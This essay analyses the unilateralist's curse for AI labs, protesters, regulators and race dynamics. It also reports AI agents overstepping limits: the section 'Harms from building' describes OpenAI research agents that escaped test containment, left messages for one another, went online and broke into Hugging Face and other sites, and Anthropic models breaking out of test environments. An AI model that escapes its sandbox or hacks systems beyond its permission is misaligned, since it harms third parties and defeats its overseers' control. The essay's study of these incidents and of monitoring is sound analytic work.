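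Readers pointed out that Bostrom and colleagues had already made the same point about vetoes, and that a panel could avoid the problem by voting. The arithmetic supports them, since a majority of five readers would rarely vote to suppress a good post. The symmetry is therefore a reason not to give each reader a veto, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should check posts for dangerous information.

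The writer suggested that ordinary upvotes and downvotes might be enough of a check. They probably are for most posts, because people learn from how others' posts fare. But a downvote can't make a home address private again after thousands of people have read it. Voters may also fail to recognise dangerous information unless an expert explains the danger, and the explanation can spread the information further. Checking posts in advance avoids these problems, but nobody can vote on a post that never appeared, so a panel that rejects too much may never find out.

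This matters for the cases where people used the curse against critics. The moderator who withheld the Portland engineer's second post about picketing OpenAI did have a veto, at least over what appeared on LessWrong. Readers' votes on the first post suggest that the moderator was not the outlier. The commenter who warned Stewart about blockades and the forum user who recommended private talks with OpenAI's staff had no veto, and Stewart and others could ignore their advice. Advice is closer to a veto when it comes from somebody who controls a critic's job or funding, and such a person should consider whether they are the pessimist in the group.

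### Whether one actor is enough

Because acting and blocking are symmetric, it may not matter which course people call the default. Suppose five labs could each build a dangerous system, and the world would be better off by one unit if none of them did. If building is the initiative, it is worth −1 and any lab can carry it out. The chance that at least one does is 58%.

The same case can be described with a joint pause as the initiative. The pause is worth +1 and needs all five labs, so any of them can spoil it by building. Each lab's estimate of the pause's value is its estimate of building's value with the sign reversed, so the same labs make the same mistakes. The chance that at least one of them spoils the pause is again 58%, so changing the default changes only the description.

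The model's test is whether one actor alone can bring about an outcome for everybody. The table applies this test to the main actors.

| Actor | What one can do alone | What it needs others for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A lab that trains a stronger model | Bring a new capability into the world | Keeping rivals from copying it |
| A lab that pauses | Delay its own models | Slowing the whole field |
| A protester | Hold a protest, and perhaps cause a backlash | Stopping a lab |
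| A national regulator with a veto | Keep a model off the market in its own country | Keeping the capability from being developed anywhere |

The lab in the first row fits the model best, as long as it can build something its rivals can't yet match. If its rivals are just a few months behind, the lab's decision to build only makes the technology arrive sooner.

By contrast, a lab that pauses stops only its own work, even though its staff may call the pause unilateral. OpenAI temporarily stopped training its models after the Hugging Face break-in, Axios reported, but it could not make other labs stop. If a lab pauses by mistake, its customers lose a useful product for a while and can probably buy a similar one elsewhere. The exception is a leading lab that others copy, since its pause might slow them all a little.

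One protester can't stop AI development, so a mistaken picket would not deprive the world of AI. Someone who objects that protesters have no right to decide the future of AI for everybody is accusing them of something they can't do. A small group could cause a backlash on its own, however, so the commenter who warned Stewart about one was right to raise it.

Regulators can come much closer. The June order against Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 was the first time the US government had told an AI company to restrict access to a model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Officials feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. The order formally covered only foreign nationals, but these included people living in the United States and some Anthropic employees. The company therefore shut off access for all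 users, so one government's order in effect blocked both models worldwide.

The government's order is a clear example of blocking alone, whether or not it was a mistake. It was fairly easy to undo. The government first let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and lifted the remaining restrictions within about two weeks. Because Anthropic had already built the models, the order kept people from using an existing capability, and it could not have kept a Chinese lab from developing the same one. A country that vetoes a United Nations resolution has a similar problem when other countries act without the resolution.

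One lab is enough to bring a capability into the world, but keeping it out altogether requires every lab able to build it to hold back, whether by choice or because its government makes it. This asymmetry remains whichever course people regard as normal, and it answers part of the critics' complaint. The curse still applies to builders who call their work the default and to regulators who call their veto a precaution.

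### Who has to prove their case

One lab is enough to introduce a good technology as well as a bad one, so the asymmetry doesn't show that building is a mistake. People who agree about who can act alone may still disagree about who should have to justify themselves.

Grace thinks that slowing AI down feels like interfering with someone else's project, and so seems to need more justification than pursuing one's own. She was describing conversations in her part of the AI safety community in 2022, and others may have had different ones. The feeling reflects a sensible principle that people should usually be free to pursue their own plans, but this principle is most convincing for plans that mainly affect the people who make them. Grace argues that AI researchers have no moral right to endanger the world, so asking them to be careful does not infringe their rights.

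She also disputes that restraint is a radical request. Her examples of technologies that people have held back over safety or ethics include nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccines against strep A. American regulators banned human trials of the strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban shows that societies can restrain a valuable technology, but it also shows how much harm caution can do, so an opponent of slowing AI could cite it too.

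Some people would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the less reversible course. This seems to favour waiting, because a lab that waits can still build a system later but may be unable to withdraw it once released. A sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the same rule would have delayed the industrial revolution. Waiting isn't fully reversible either, since building the system later can't help people who die in the meantime.

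The model offers a way to assign the burden of proof without choosing a default. Bostrom and colleagues ask each actor for extra caution when several could act. That caution is a burden of proof, and it grows with the number of actors who can bring about the outcome alone. If four labs can each build a system, each should require a stronger case before building. A regulator that is the only one able to stop them needs no such margin, but if four regulators can each stop them, each should require a stronger case before blocking.

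Bostrom and colleagues calculated their thresholds by assuming that initiatives are worth zero on average. If the average is m instead, and estimates are as noisy as before, a lone actor's best guess of an initiative's value is halfway between m and their own estimate. Someone who thinks that new technologies are typically worth +1 should therefore build unless their estimate is below −1, which puts the burden on the objectors, while someone who thinks they are typically worth −1 should build only if their estimate is above +1.

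Much of the dispute about defaults depends on what AI is compared with. Defenders of the labs tend to compare it with earlier technologies, most of which turned out well, while critics compare it with the few projects whose own leaders thought the work might cause a catastrophe.

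## How the harms of warning and of building compare

People who agree about who has to justify themselves can still doubt that one rule should cover both a protest and a training run. The two differ in how much harm they could do, whether anyone could repair it, how many people could carry one out, and how likely those people are to make the same mistake. The comparison starts with how a warning could do harm, because that is less obvious than how a dangerous machine could.

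### Warnings that attract builders

The most serious harm anyone has traced to a warning about AI is the founding of a frontier lab. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, part of the motivation for starting OpenAI was Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which took the fear of extinction from AI from blogs to the bestseller lists. Bostrom and his colleagues had drafted their paper on the unilateralist's curse a year before the book came out. In a survey of 17 AI safety experts, the METR researcher Daniel Filan said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

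A user of the Effective Altruism Forum fears the same effect on governments. Some will hear that AI is dangerous and hold back, but others will hear that it is powerful and want it first. The user supports a pause but was about 50:50 on whether campaigning for one does more good than harm. Someone replied that it was too late to worry because the labs already had enough money and talent for a race. They added that governments joining in might even slow AI development by splitting up the talent and chips. The first user answered that attention to AI could still grow a lot.

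OpenAI's founders had other reasons to build, including their distrust of Google, so the book deserves only part of the credit or blame. This argument also works against critics only if the builder they attracted does harm, so a person who thinks OpenAI has been good for the world should count its founding in the book's favour.

### Hostility and polarisation

There is little evidence that protest has turned lab staff against safety, as opponents of the 2023 picket feared it would. The staff petition of July 2026 suggests that three years of protests had not made slowing down taboo inside the labs, though more people might have signed without the protests.

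Polarisation would be harder to repair. Felix de Simone is an organiser at PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. He said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that climate change had become a partisan issue in the United States and that his movement had to avoid this "at all costs". Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, thinks a mass movement would end up with crude messages and unworkable proposals, and fears it would squander the credibility of experts and the public's vague support for regulation. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that whoever is organised will shape the result.

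AI was becoming a political fight without much help from protesters. In August 2025, a network of political funds called Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's Greg Brockman, launched with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry. If AI becomes a partisan issue, it will be hard to put much of the blame on demonstrations of a few hundred people. The results of quiet persuasion have also proved fragile, since President Trump cancelled President Biden's executive order on AI, which safety advocates had welcomed.

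Some people on LessWrong worry that campaigners will build political support and then lose control of it. The labs might set up a sham body to regulate themselves, get it written into a treaty, and use it to ban everyone's research except their own. One precedent they cite is the Interstate Commerce Commission, which was meant to restrain the American railroads but which the railroads may have used to suppress competition. PauseAI's organisers answer that a movement with one specific demand is harder to hijack than a crowd with a general grievance. Whoever is right, one overconfident protester couldn't do this kind of harm alone.

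### What confrontation does to a movement

Researchers call the most confrontational part of a movement its radical flank. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, told Transformer that a radical flank can help the whole movement by drawing attention to the issue, or can taint it, particularly through violence. For example, Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the roadblocks, and the group said they had failed. But Social Change Lab credits them with making insulation a much more prominent issue, after which moderate groups won changes in policy. This is a single case, and British energy bills rose steeply soon afterwards, which would have made insulation more popular anyway.

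The numbers are firmer for Europe's campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to the crops rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece. Most of the protests were small, such as one in which activists dressed as superheroes took over Monsanto's headquarters. Supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products, and the European Union in effect stopped approving new crops for about three years. But the polls show only that opinion changed during the protests. Mad cow disease in 1996 and the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997 also alarmed Europeans.

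The campaign against GM crops had a lasting effect in Europe, where farmers were growing only about 0.1 million hectares of them by 2018, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. If the crops were safe and useful, as most scientists believe, the campaign's greatest harm was keeping them off most European farms. A movement that stopped a beneficial form of AI could do far more harm in the same way. But a few activists could not have won the campaign against GM crops alone, because it needed farmers, consumer groups, supermarkets and sympathetic politicians in several governments.

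### The hunger strikes

In 2025 a few people in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligent AI. They addressed their demands to the labs, whereas recent climate hunger strikers had usually addressed theirs to governments. Michaël Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London because he thought companies could easily ignore a one-day protest.

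The hunger strikes attracted press coverage, and the labs carried on. The clearest danger was to the strikers' own health. Leicht has warned that a popular movement risks linking respectable safety organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters". That could apply to hunger strikers outside an office, but it is a prediction, and nobody seems to have measured the effect.

Trazzi later organised a protest called Stop the AI Race, which brought between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. Among other things, the protesters demanded that chief executives commit to pausing if everyone else did. This demand fits the principle of conformity rather well, since no lab would have to stop until its rivals had agreed to stop too.

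### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Violence is separate from warning, and the main protest groups have treated it that way. In late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that a senior member of the group Stop AI had purportedly made. Stop AI and PauseAI both issued statements condemning violence.

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. His backpack reportedly contained a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Within two days police also arrested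 two people for shooting at the house, but they reportedly had no connection with him. Police released them while the investigation continued.

According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), a judge set a date for the man's preliminary hearing on 8 July, and new details emerged about his mental health. At that point no court had decided whether he threw the Molotov cocktail or why.

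People who worked on AI were quick to condemn the attack, but many others celebrated it on social media. That reaction doesn't suggest the attack won the labs much public sympathy. The celebration is also bad for safety groups, because it may encourage someone else to try. *Body Bags Found Outside OpenAI HQ* (Dellinger, 2026) cites a report that executives across Silicon Valley increasingly feared for their lives. The body bags were part of a peaceful protest by two other groups against OpenAI's work for the Department of Defense. Dellinger explained that they were not a threat, but someone who saw only the headline might easily think they were.

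Talk of extinction might push someone towards violence. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, after clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. He said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down. However, Transformer points out that decades of dire climate warnings have not led to the violence one might expect, and argues that political organising gives angry people something better to do. This is only partly reassuring, because climate campaigners rarely say that a few identifiable companies may kill everyone within years.

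The model behind the curse does capture one feature of political violence: as more people become alarmed about AI, it becomes likely that one of them will do something that almost all the rest would reject. Suppose an attack is worth −4, so plainly wrong that only about one person in 30,000 would misjudge it as worthwhile. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about one in 6,000 among five people and 96% among 100,000. Urging campaigners to consult each other won't prevent such an attack, because an attacker is unlikely to ask. Relying on the police, and on movements that refuse to excuse violence, makes more sense than discouraging lawful protest.

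### Harms from building

The best-documented harm from building frontier models is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was training and testing research models in settings meant to keep them off the internet. Agents running on these models found ways around the restrictions, left messages for one another and got online. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a resulting outage in early July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI repaired the affected system and restarted its tests.

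One test consisted of 898 hacking problems, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. Agents that were stuck regained internet access, looked for answers elsewhere, and over several days broke into Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Some agents declined to take part. An outside investigation put the number involved at about 700 (The Irish Times, *Report finds 700 ‘rogue’ OpenAI agents worked together on hack*, 2026). Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own models four days later.

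OpenAI judged that its tests were safe, and Hugging Face, which had no say, suffered when that judgement turned out to be wrong. This isn't a simple case of an optimist overrating a plan, because nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face. The company's error was to trust its containment. It ran the tests without the safeguards that its public models have, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities, and it didn't monitor the agents' reasoning. It later found that the monitoring it had by August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

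OpenAI deactivated the research model mainly responsible and restricted access to it. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI said the work had caused significant costs and delays, and called the incident a "warning shot" that showed loss of control was possible.

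The unauthorised activity went well beyond Hugging Face. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations, according to *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The company was still analysing about 50 petabytes of data, and said that Hugging Face remained the most severe case it had found (Prokerala, *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents*, 2026). Smalley's *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (2026) reported that the agents had taken data, most of it public, from 55 targeted websites. Outside researchers also found undisclosed attacks on Australian government sites and signs that agents might still have been active in September, after OpenAI had tightened its controls (Nolan, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, 2026).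 According to CTech, Anthropic's models had also broken out of their test environments and gained access to three organisations' systems in incidents going back to April.

Some of this became public only because outsiders published it. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The day after they published their report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*. It is hard to see who would have been better off if the researchers had kept quiet to protect the safety community's relations with OpenAI.

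Building these models also has benefits. When it first disclosed the break-in, OpenAI (2026) argued that models with advanced hacking skills can help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. Hugging Face's security team had used AI agents to detect and stop the intrusion, and its own open-source models to help reconstruct what had happened. The tests also revealed abilities that OpenAI needed to know about. The largest hoped-for benefits, such as cures for many deadly diseases, are mostly still to come, and so are the worst harms that critics fear. A comparison based only on what has happened so far would therefore leave out most of what both sides care about.

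### Comparing the two on four points

The table separates acts that people often lump together as "advocacy", because a picket has little in common with a firebomb.

| Act | Worst plausible outcome | Can anyone undo it? | Who could do it | Do they judge independently? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lawful protest | Lost allies and a polarised issue | Often, but polarisation can last for decades | Almost anyone | Partly, though many have read the same authors |
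| Widely read warning | A new lab or government programme | No | The few people with a large audience | Partly, for the same reason |
| Violent attack | Deaths, and discredit for peaceful groups | No | Almost anyone | Often, since an attacker may consult nobody |
| Training a stronger frontier model | Human extinction or permanent loss of control | No | A handful of companies | Only partly, since labs share staff, methods and assumptions |

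Protesting against AI and training a frontier model differ most in how bad the worst outcome could be. An influential book that warns about AI falls somewhere between the two. It could contribute to the same catastrophe as a new lab, but only if it inspires someone to build one, and later decisions could still prevent the catastrophe.

OpenAI deactivated the model behind the break-in, but that limits the harm less than it seems to, since the company expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon. By contrast, a picket ends when the protesters go home, though any resentment it caused may last longer.

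The number of possible actors supports the people who warn protesters about the curse. Suppose that a hundred people could each organise a protest worth −1, and that any two of them have errors with a correlation of 0.5. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 84%. For five labs with equally correlated errors, the earlier figure was 41%. (Each −1 is measured in typical errors, so it stands for far more harm in the case of the labs.)

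Shared errors also make consultation less useful. OpenAI and Anthropic both trusted their test environments too much during the same few months. If either had asked the other whether such precautions were good enough, the other might well have said yes.

### Stricter scrutiny, or scrutiny in proportion

A bad protest is therefore an easier mistake to make than a bad training run, but a less harmful one. The same rule can account for both differences. Suppose the possible value of a training run, and the errors people make in judging it, are a thousand times as large as for a picket. The threshold for a training run in Bostrom and colleagues' simple case then grows a thousandfold. Each of four labs would need an estimate above 1,000 instead of 1, while each of a thousand potential picketers would still need one above 3.2.

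About 1% of the picketers' estimates would pass, compared with about 24% of the labs'. A would-be picketer needs to be much more favourable than people in that position usually are, while a lab needs to expect about 300 times as much good as the picketer does. Someone who cites the curse only against pickets leaves out this requirement on labs.

The argument so far supports scrutiny in proportion to the stakes, and a stricter standard for builders needs a further reason. Financial interest is a better reason than irreversibility, which already makes a loss bigger and shouldn't be counted twice. If shares worth billions raise a lab's estimate of the value of building, the lab should raise its threshold for going ahead by the same amount. Protesters seldom have money at stake, but they can be attached to what they have done. It must be hard to conclude that a hunger strike was a mistake after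 going without food for a week.

The stakes of building AI include benefits as well as dangers. People who expect AI to cure most diseases and people who expect it to kill everyone both think the decision to build it matters enormously. Only someone who regards AI as a fairly ordinary product can say that training a model deserves no more scrutiny than protesting against it.

Delay does lose more when the benefits are large, so proportionate scrutiny can't mean waiting indefinitely. In the earlier comparison of decision rules, a majority vote among five labs did better by 0.26 on average than letting any lab go ahead. For a picket, a gain of that size might justify a few days of asking around. For a decision with a thousand times as much at stake, it would justify a thousand times the burden. Some useful scrutiny would be far less burdensome than that. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging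 Face, the company was already monitoring most of its staff's use of AI coding agents, and it could have monitored its hacking tests without limiting the capabilities the models could show.

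## Whether labs build from optimism or from fear of rivals

Closer scrutiny of a lab's judgement helps most if the lab is building because of bad judgement, as in the unilateralist's curse. But a lab may share its critics' view of the danger and keep building because its rivals will build anyway. In such a race, each company goes faster than it would like because it fears what the others will do or gain.

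### What each explanation predicts

A race can end badly even if nobody misjudges anything. Suppose two labs can each build a system that gives its builder 1.5 units of benefit and does one unit of harm to each lab. If neither builds, both get 0. If both build, each gains 1.5 but suffers two units of harm, for a total of −0.5. If only one builds, it gets +0.5 and the other gets −1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each lab does better by building whether or not the other does, yet both would prefer that neither built.

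Showing these labs more evidence of the harm would be pointless, because they already know how large it is. If one lab held back on its own, that wouldn't help either, since it would end up at −1. A vote would work only if the result bound both labs.

| | If the curse explains building | If a race explains it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who builds | Those who most overrate the results | Also those who think everyone should stop |
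| Effect of better shared judgement | The optimists hold back | Little, unless rivals hold back too |
| Effect of new evidence of danger | Fewer labs build | Little, and some labs may hurry |
| Response to a joint halt that everyone can verify | The optimists see no need for it | Most labs accept |

A lab's leader can fit both columns, for example by being optimistic about AI and still wishing that everyone would build it more slowly.

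### The "suicide region"

Armstrong and Bostrom, who both worked on the curse, also studied races. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, they and Carl Shulman argued in 2016 that intense competition would push countries or companies to sacrifice safety for speed, which they called a "race to the precipice".

*Strategic Preemption*, which dates from December 2025 and has a revised draft from May 2026, offers a newer model. Its two players stand for the United States and China, though it takes its examples of their motives from the leaders of AI companies. Each is deciding whether to be the first to deploy artificial general intelligence. Deploying it costs I. With probability π the system is aligned and is worth V, of which the other player gets a share S. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player D, including the one that held back. The expected payoffs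 are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels out of the comparison. The player should deploy first whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π), no matter how large D is.

For example, suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), the system has an 80% chance of being aligned, deploying it costs 10, and each player would lose 100 in a disaster. Both players will want to deploy first if the technology is worth more than 12.5, but the leader can expect a net gain only if it is worth more than 37.5. If the technology is worth 20, the leader expects to lose 14 but deploys anyway, because the follower expects to lose 20. The range between the two thresholds is the "suicide region". If each player would lose 200 in a disaster, the region would stretch from 12.5 to 62.5.

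In this basic version, greater fear of ruin neither slows the players down nor speeds them up. It speeds a player up only if that player thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's. The advantage of going first is then, with S still at 0:

π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

The last term is the "saviour premium", the extra value of keeping a less careful rival from going first. Suppose a player gives its own system an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's 70%. If a disaster would mean a loss of 50, the threshold for deploying falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If the loss would be 100, the threshold falls to zero, and the player would deploy a worthless system just to keep the rival from deploying a more dangerous one. The threshold rises if the player thinks the rival's system is safer, reaching 25 when the rival's chance is 90% and the loss would be 100.

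The paper presents this result as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but the mechanism is different. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, an actor goes ahead because it underestimates the harm, and this happens less often when the harm is greater. In the race, a player hurries because it takes the harm seriously and distrusts its rival, so greater harm makes it hurry more.

The two mechanisms can still work together, because a lab's leader has to estimate how much safer their own lab is than its rivals. Suppose all labs have the same 80% chance of success, the technology has a value of 6.25, and a disaster has a value of −100. A leader will then deploy if they think their rival's chance of success is at least five percentage points below their own. If five leaders judge their rivals with independent errors that are typically about five points, each has a 16% chance of making that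 mistake, and the chance that at least one does is 58%, as in the basic model. The first to deploy is the leader who most underrates their rivals' safety, who need not be the most optimistic about AI.

The model's bleak result depends on leaving out the possibility that nobody deploys. It compares deploying first only with letting the rival deploy. If neither player in the example deployed, both would get 0 instead of −14 or −20. The paper defends this omission on the grounds that the race is already under way, so each player has to take the rival's acceleration for granted. It contrasts its model with an earlier one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. That model starts before the race does, and its players can settle into holding back together if the harm from a disaster would outweigh the gain from going first.

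*Strategic Preemption* also doubts that voluntary pauses can work, because they leave the payoffs unchanged, and suggests changing the payoffs instead. In the example, a treaty that gave the loser 40% of the winnings would delay deployment until the expected benefits outweighed the combined harm to both players. So would making whoever deployed an unsafe system forfeit 200, twice one player's loss from a disaster. The paper concedes that nobody could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but argues that a smaller sum would still help. Letting rivals check on each other would calm the race while both were far from the finish. Near the end it could backfire, because a player who saw that it was about to lose might rush out an unsafe system.

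### A test proposed in 2025

Matthew Barnett, who argued in a May 2025 forum discussion that the curse mattered mainly for bad projects, also doubted that the labs were in a trap. His opponent thought they were, because a company a few months behind might lose money on its sales while its competitors earned healthy margins, which gave it a strong reason to accept slightly more danger. Each company would count only the risk it added to what its rivals had already created. If five labs take turns adding one percentage point to the chance of disaster, and each does so four times, the chance rises by 20 points, though no lab chose to add more than one point at a time.

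The opponent did not think most labs or governments would want a permanent ban, even without competition. People who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more could still expect the benefits of AI to outweigh the harms. But the opponent thought most company leaders who believed they might succeed would want a year or two for safety testing if competition allowed it.

Barnett accepted that competition sped up AI development, but doubted that it made development much faster than was best for society. He thought that executives such as Google's Sundar Pichai mostly wanted ordinary profits. He argued that if the labs wanted collective restraint but felt compelled to go on, they would support measures to slow everyone down while moving as fast as they could in the meantime. As far as he knew, they were not lobbying for any such measures.

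This was a fair test, but failing it in 2025 did not prove much, since companies may not lobby for a policy they think no government will adopt. Musk had already signed the 2023 pause letter while founding xAI, which is much like the behavior Barnett described.

### Calls for a conditional pause

A little over a year after Barnett proposed his test, the labs were publicly asking for restraint. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that AI systems might become able to design and train their own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. They wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. They expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other leading developers did too and there was a way to verify it.

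They also explain why a coordinated pause would be difficult. Several well-funded labs in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. Somebody would have to decide what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a lab that secretly carried on could take the lead.

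Fortune (2026) overstated this when it described Anthropic as urging an industry-wide pause, since Anthropic did not ask anyone to stop at that point. Anthropic came closer to the conditional commitment that Michaël Trazzi's protesters had demanded in March, but it said only what it expected to do.

The staff statement "Pacing the Frontier" came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. It asked only that the US government back an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, Axios reported.

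In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatures. Of these, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, and 267 were anonymous. Willison put the total at 1,324 by early August, including Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Thinking Machines all signed, as did Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. According to Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Musk's lab was the one conspicuous absence.

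OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI said that AI development might someday become so fast that the world would need to pace it, and Anthropic cited its own research from June. Only a small share of lab employees appear to have signed. Mowshowitz quoted a rough count, based on workforce sizes from LinkedIn, of about 10% at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind.

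The signatures also do not show that all these people would accept a joint halt. They asked for tools to slow down, not a pause, and they disagreed about whether anyone should use them. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. His colleague Vie McCoy was "not in favor of stopping". The Decoder reported that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a planned approach would be better than a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would have preferred the labs to design the arrangements themselves before the government stepped in.

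Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligent AI, thought the wording was much too soft. He wanted it to mention an option to stop before automated research ran out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with him about the danger but thought many signers would have refused a statement that used the word "stop". If he is right about the signers, far more lab employees want a general slowdown than a general halt.

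### Pachocki's essay and what followed

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the plainest account of a race from inside a lab. In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs had shared safety standards, and he wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce them. He also said that OpenAI would unilaterally hold back further scaling where needed.

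In the same essay, he wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because this was "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". Yet he did not think researchers collectively should greatly accelerate the field. The race model, unlike the curse, predicts that someone in his position would help build a technology faster than he thinks the field as a whole should.

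Pachocki's own reason for continuing was the need to defend against other dangerous AI, for example by securing computer systems before attackers could break into them. He thought this was the best argument for quickly training much smarter models. It is also an argument about rivals, though the rivals include criminals and rogue AI agents as well as other companies.

The labs and the politicians each wanted the other to act. The staff had asked Washington for help in July. Two days before Pachocki's essay, the letter published by the New York State Assembly had appealed to the labs themselves, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. The appeal was not meant to replace legislation. The labs had asked the government to end the race, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause altogether that week. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said,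 according to Axios.

Since then the companies have become more specific. In November, Pachocki suggested that each lab adopt "common limits" and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The limits would depend partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Labs could adopt such limits without a joint agreement, which may matter legally because an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement had warned that a coordinated slowdown could raise antitrust problems.

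Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. But he thought loss had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect what models learn later through reinforcement learning, such as coding and solving science problems. Loss figures also give rivals a clue to how close a lab is to a breakthrough. In the suicide-region model, that knowledge eases the race early on but could intensify it at the end.

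Anthropic has also begun to publish how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that these numbers would probably change if the labs coordinated on pacing, so Anthropic expects to behave differently once its rivals are bound too.

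### Whether a lab can simply stop

An obvious reply is that a company worried about its own speed can slow down without waiting for anyone. In June, Willison (2026) published a proposal under which whichever lab had the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, but would give everyone else access. Willison did not want a slowdown, and was criticising Anthropic for using its best model to advance the frontier itself. Willison was wrong to think that the frontier would by definition stand still, because other labs could use the model to build a better one, and the labs could keep overtaking one another indefinitely.

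The simpler version, in which a lab just stops, doesn't have this flaw. Anthropic answered that one lab could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less", since it would change which lab leads without starting the wider deliberation the world needs. If the least cautious developers caught up during the pause, everyone might be less safe.

This answer is right about a long pause by one of several closely matched labs. It is weaker for a lab with a clear lead, because followers copy the leader and would slow down somewhat too. It is also weaker for a short pause. OpenAI paused part of its work after the July break-in, but it still released GPT-6 Astra in early September and remained one of the leading labs. That suggests a lab can stop parts of its work for several weeks without falling far behind, though it doesn't show how far a year-long pause would set it back.

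OpenAI had already promised to stop alone in some circumstances. Under its safety policy, it will pause development if a model reaches the "critical" level of risk, until it has better controls. Nolan reported that several outside experts told Fortune the July incident might have met that standard, and that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did. A promise like this makes no sense if stopping alone is always useless. So the labs' real position seems to be that they will stop alone in an emergency but not merely because the field is moving too fast.

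An employee can also stop by quitting. Jacob Coxon signed "Pacing the Frontier" while he worked at Anthropic, and in September he announced that he was leaving because he did not want to contribute to its race with OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post that Axios quoted. His departure probably had little direct effect on either company's speed. But he gave up his job, so his departure is better evidence of what he believed than his signature was.

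### Race, self-interest or both

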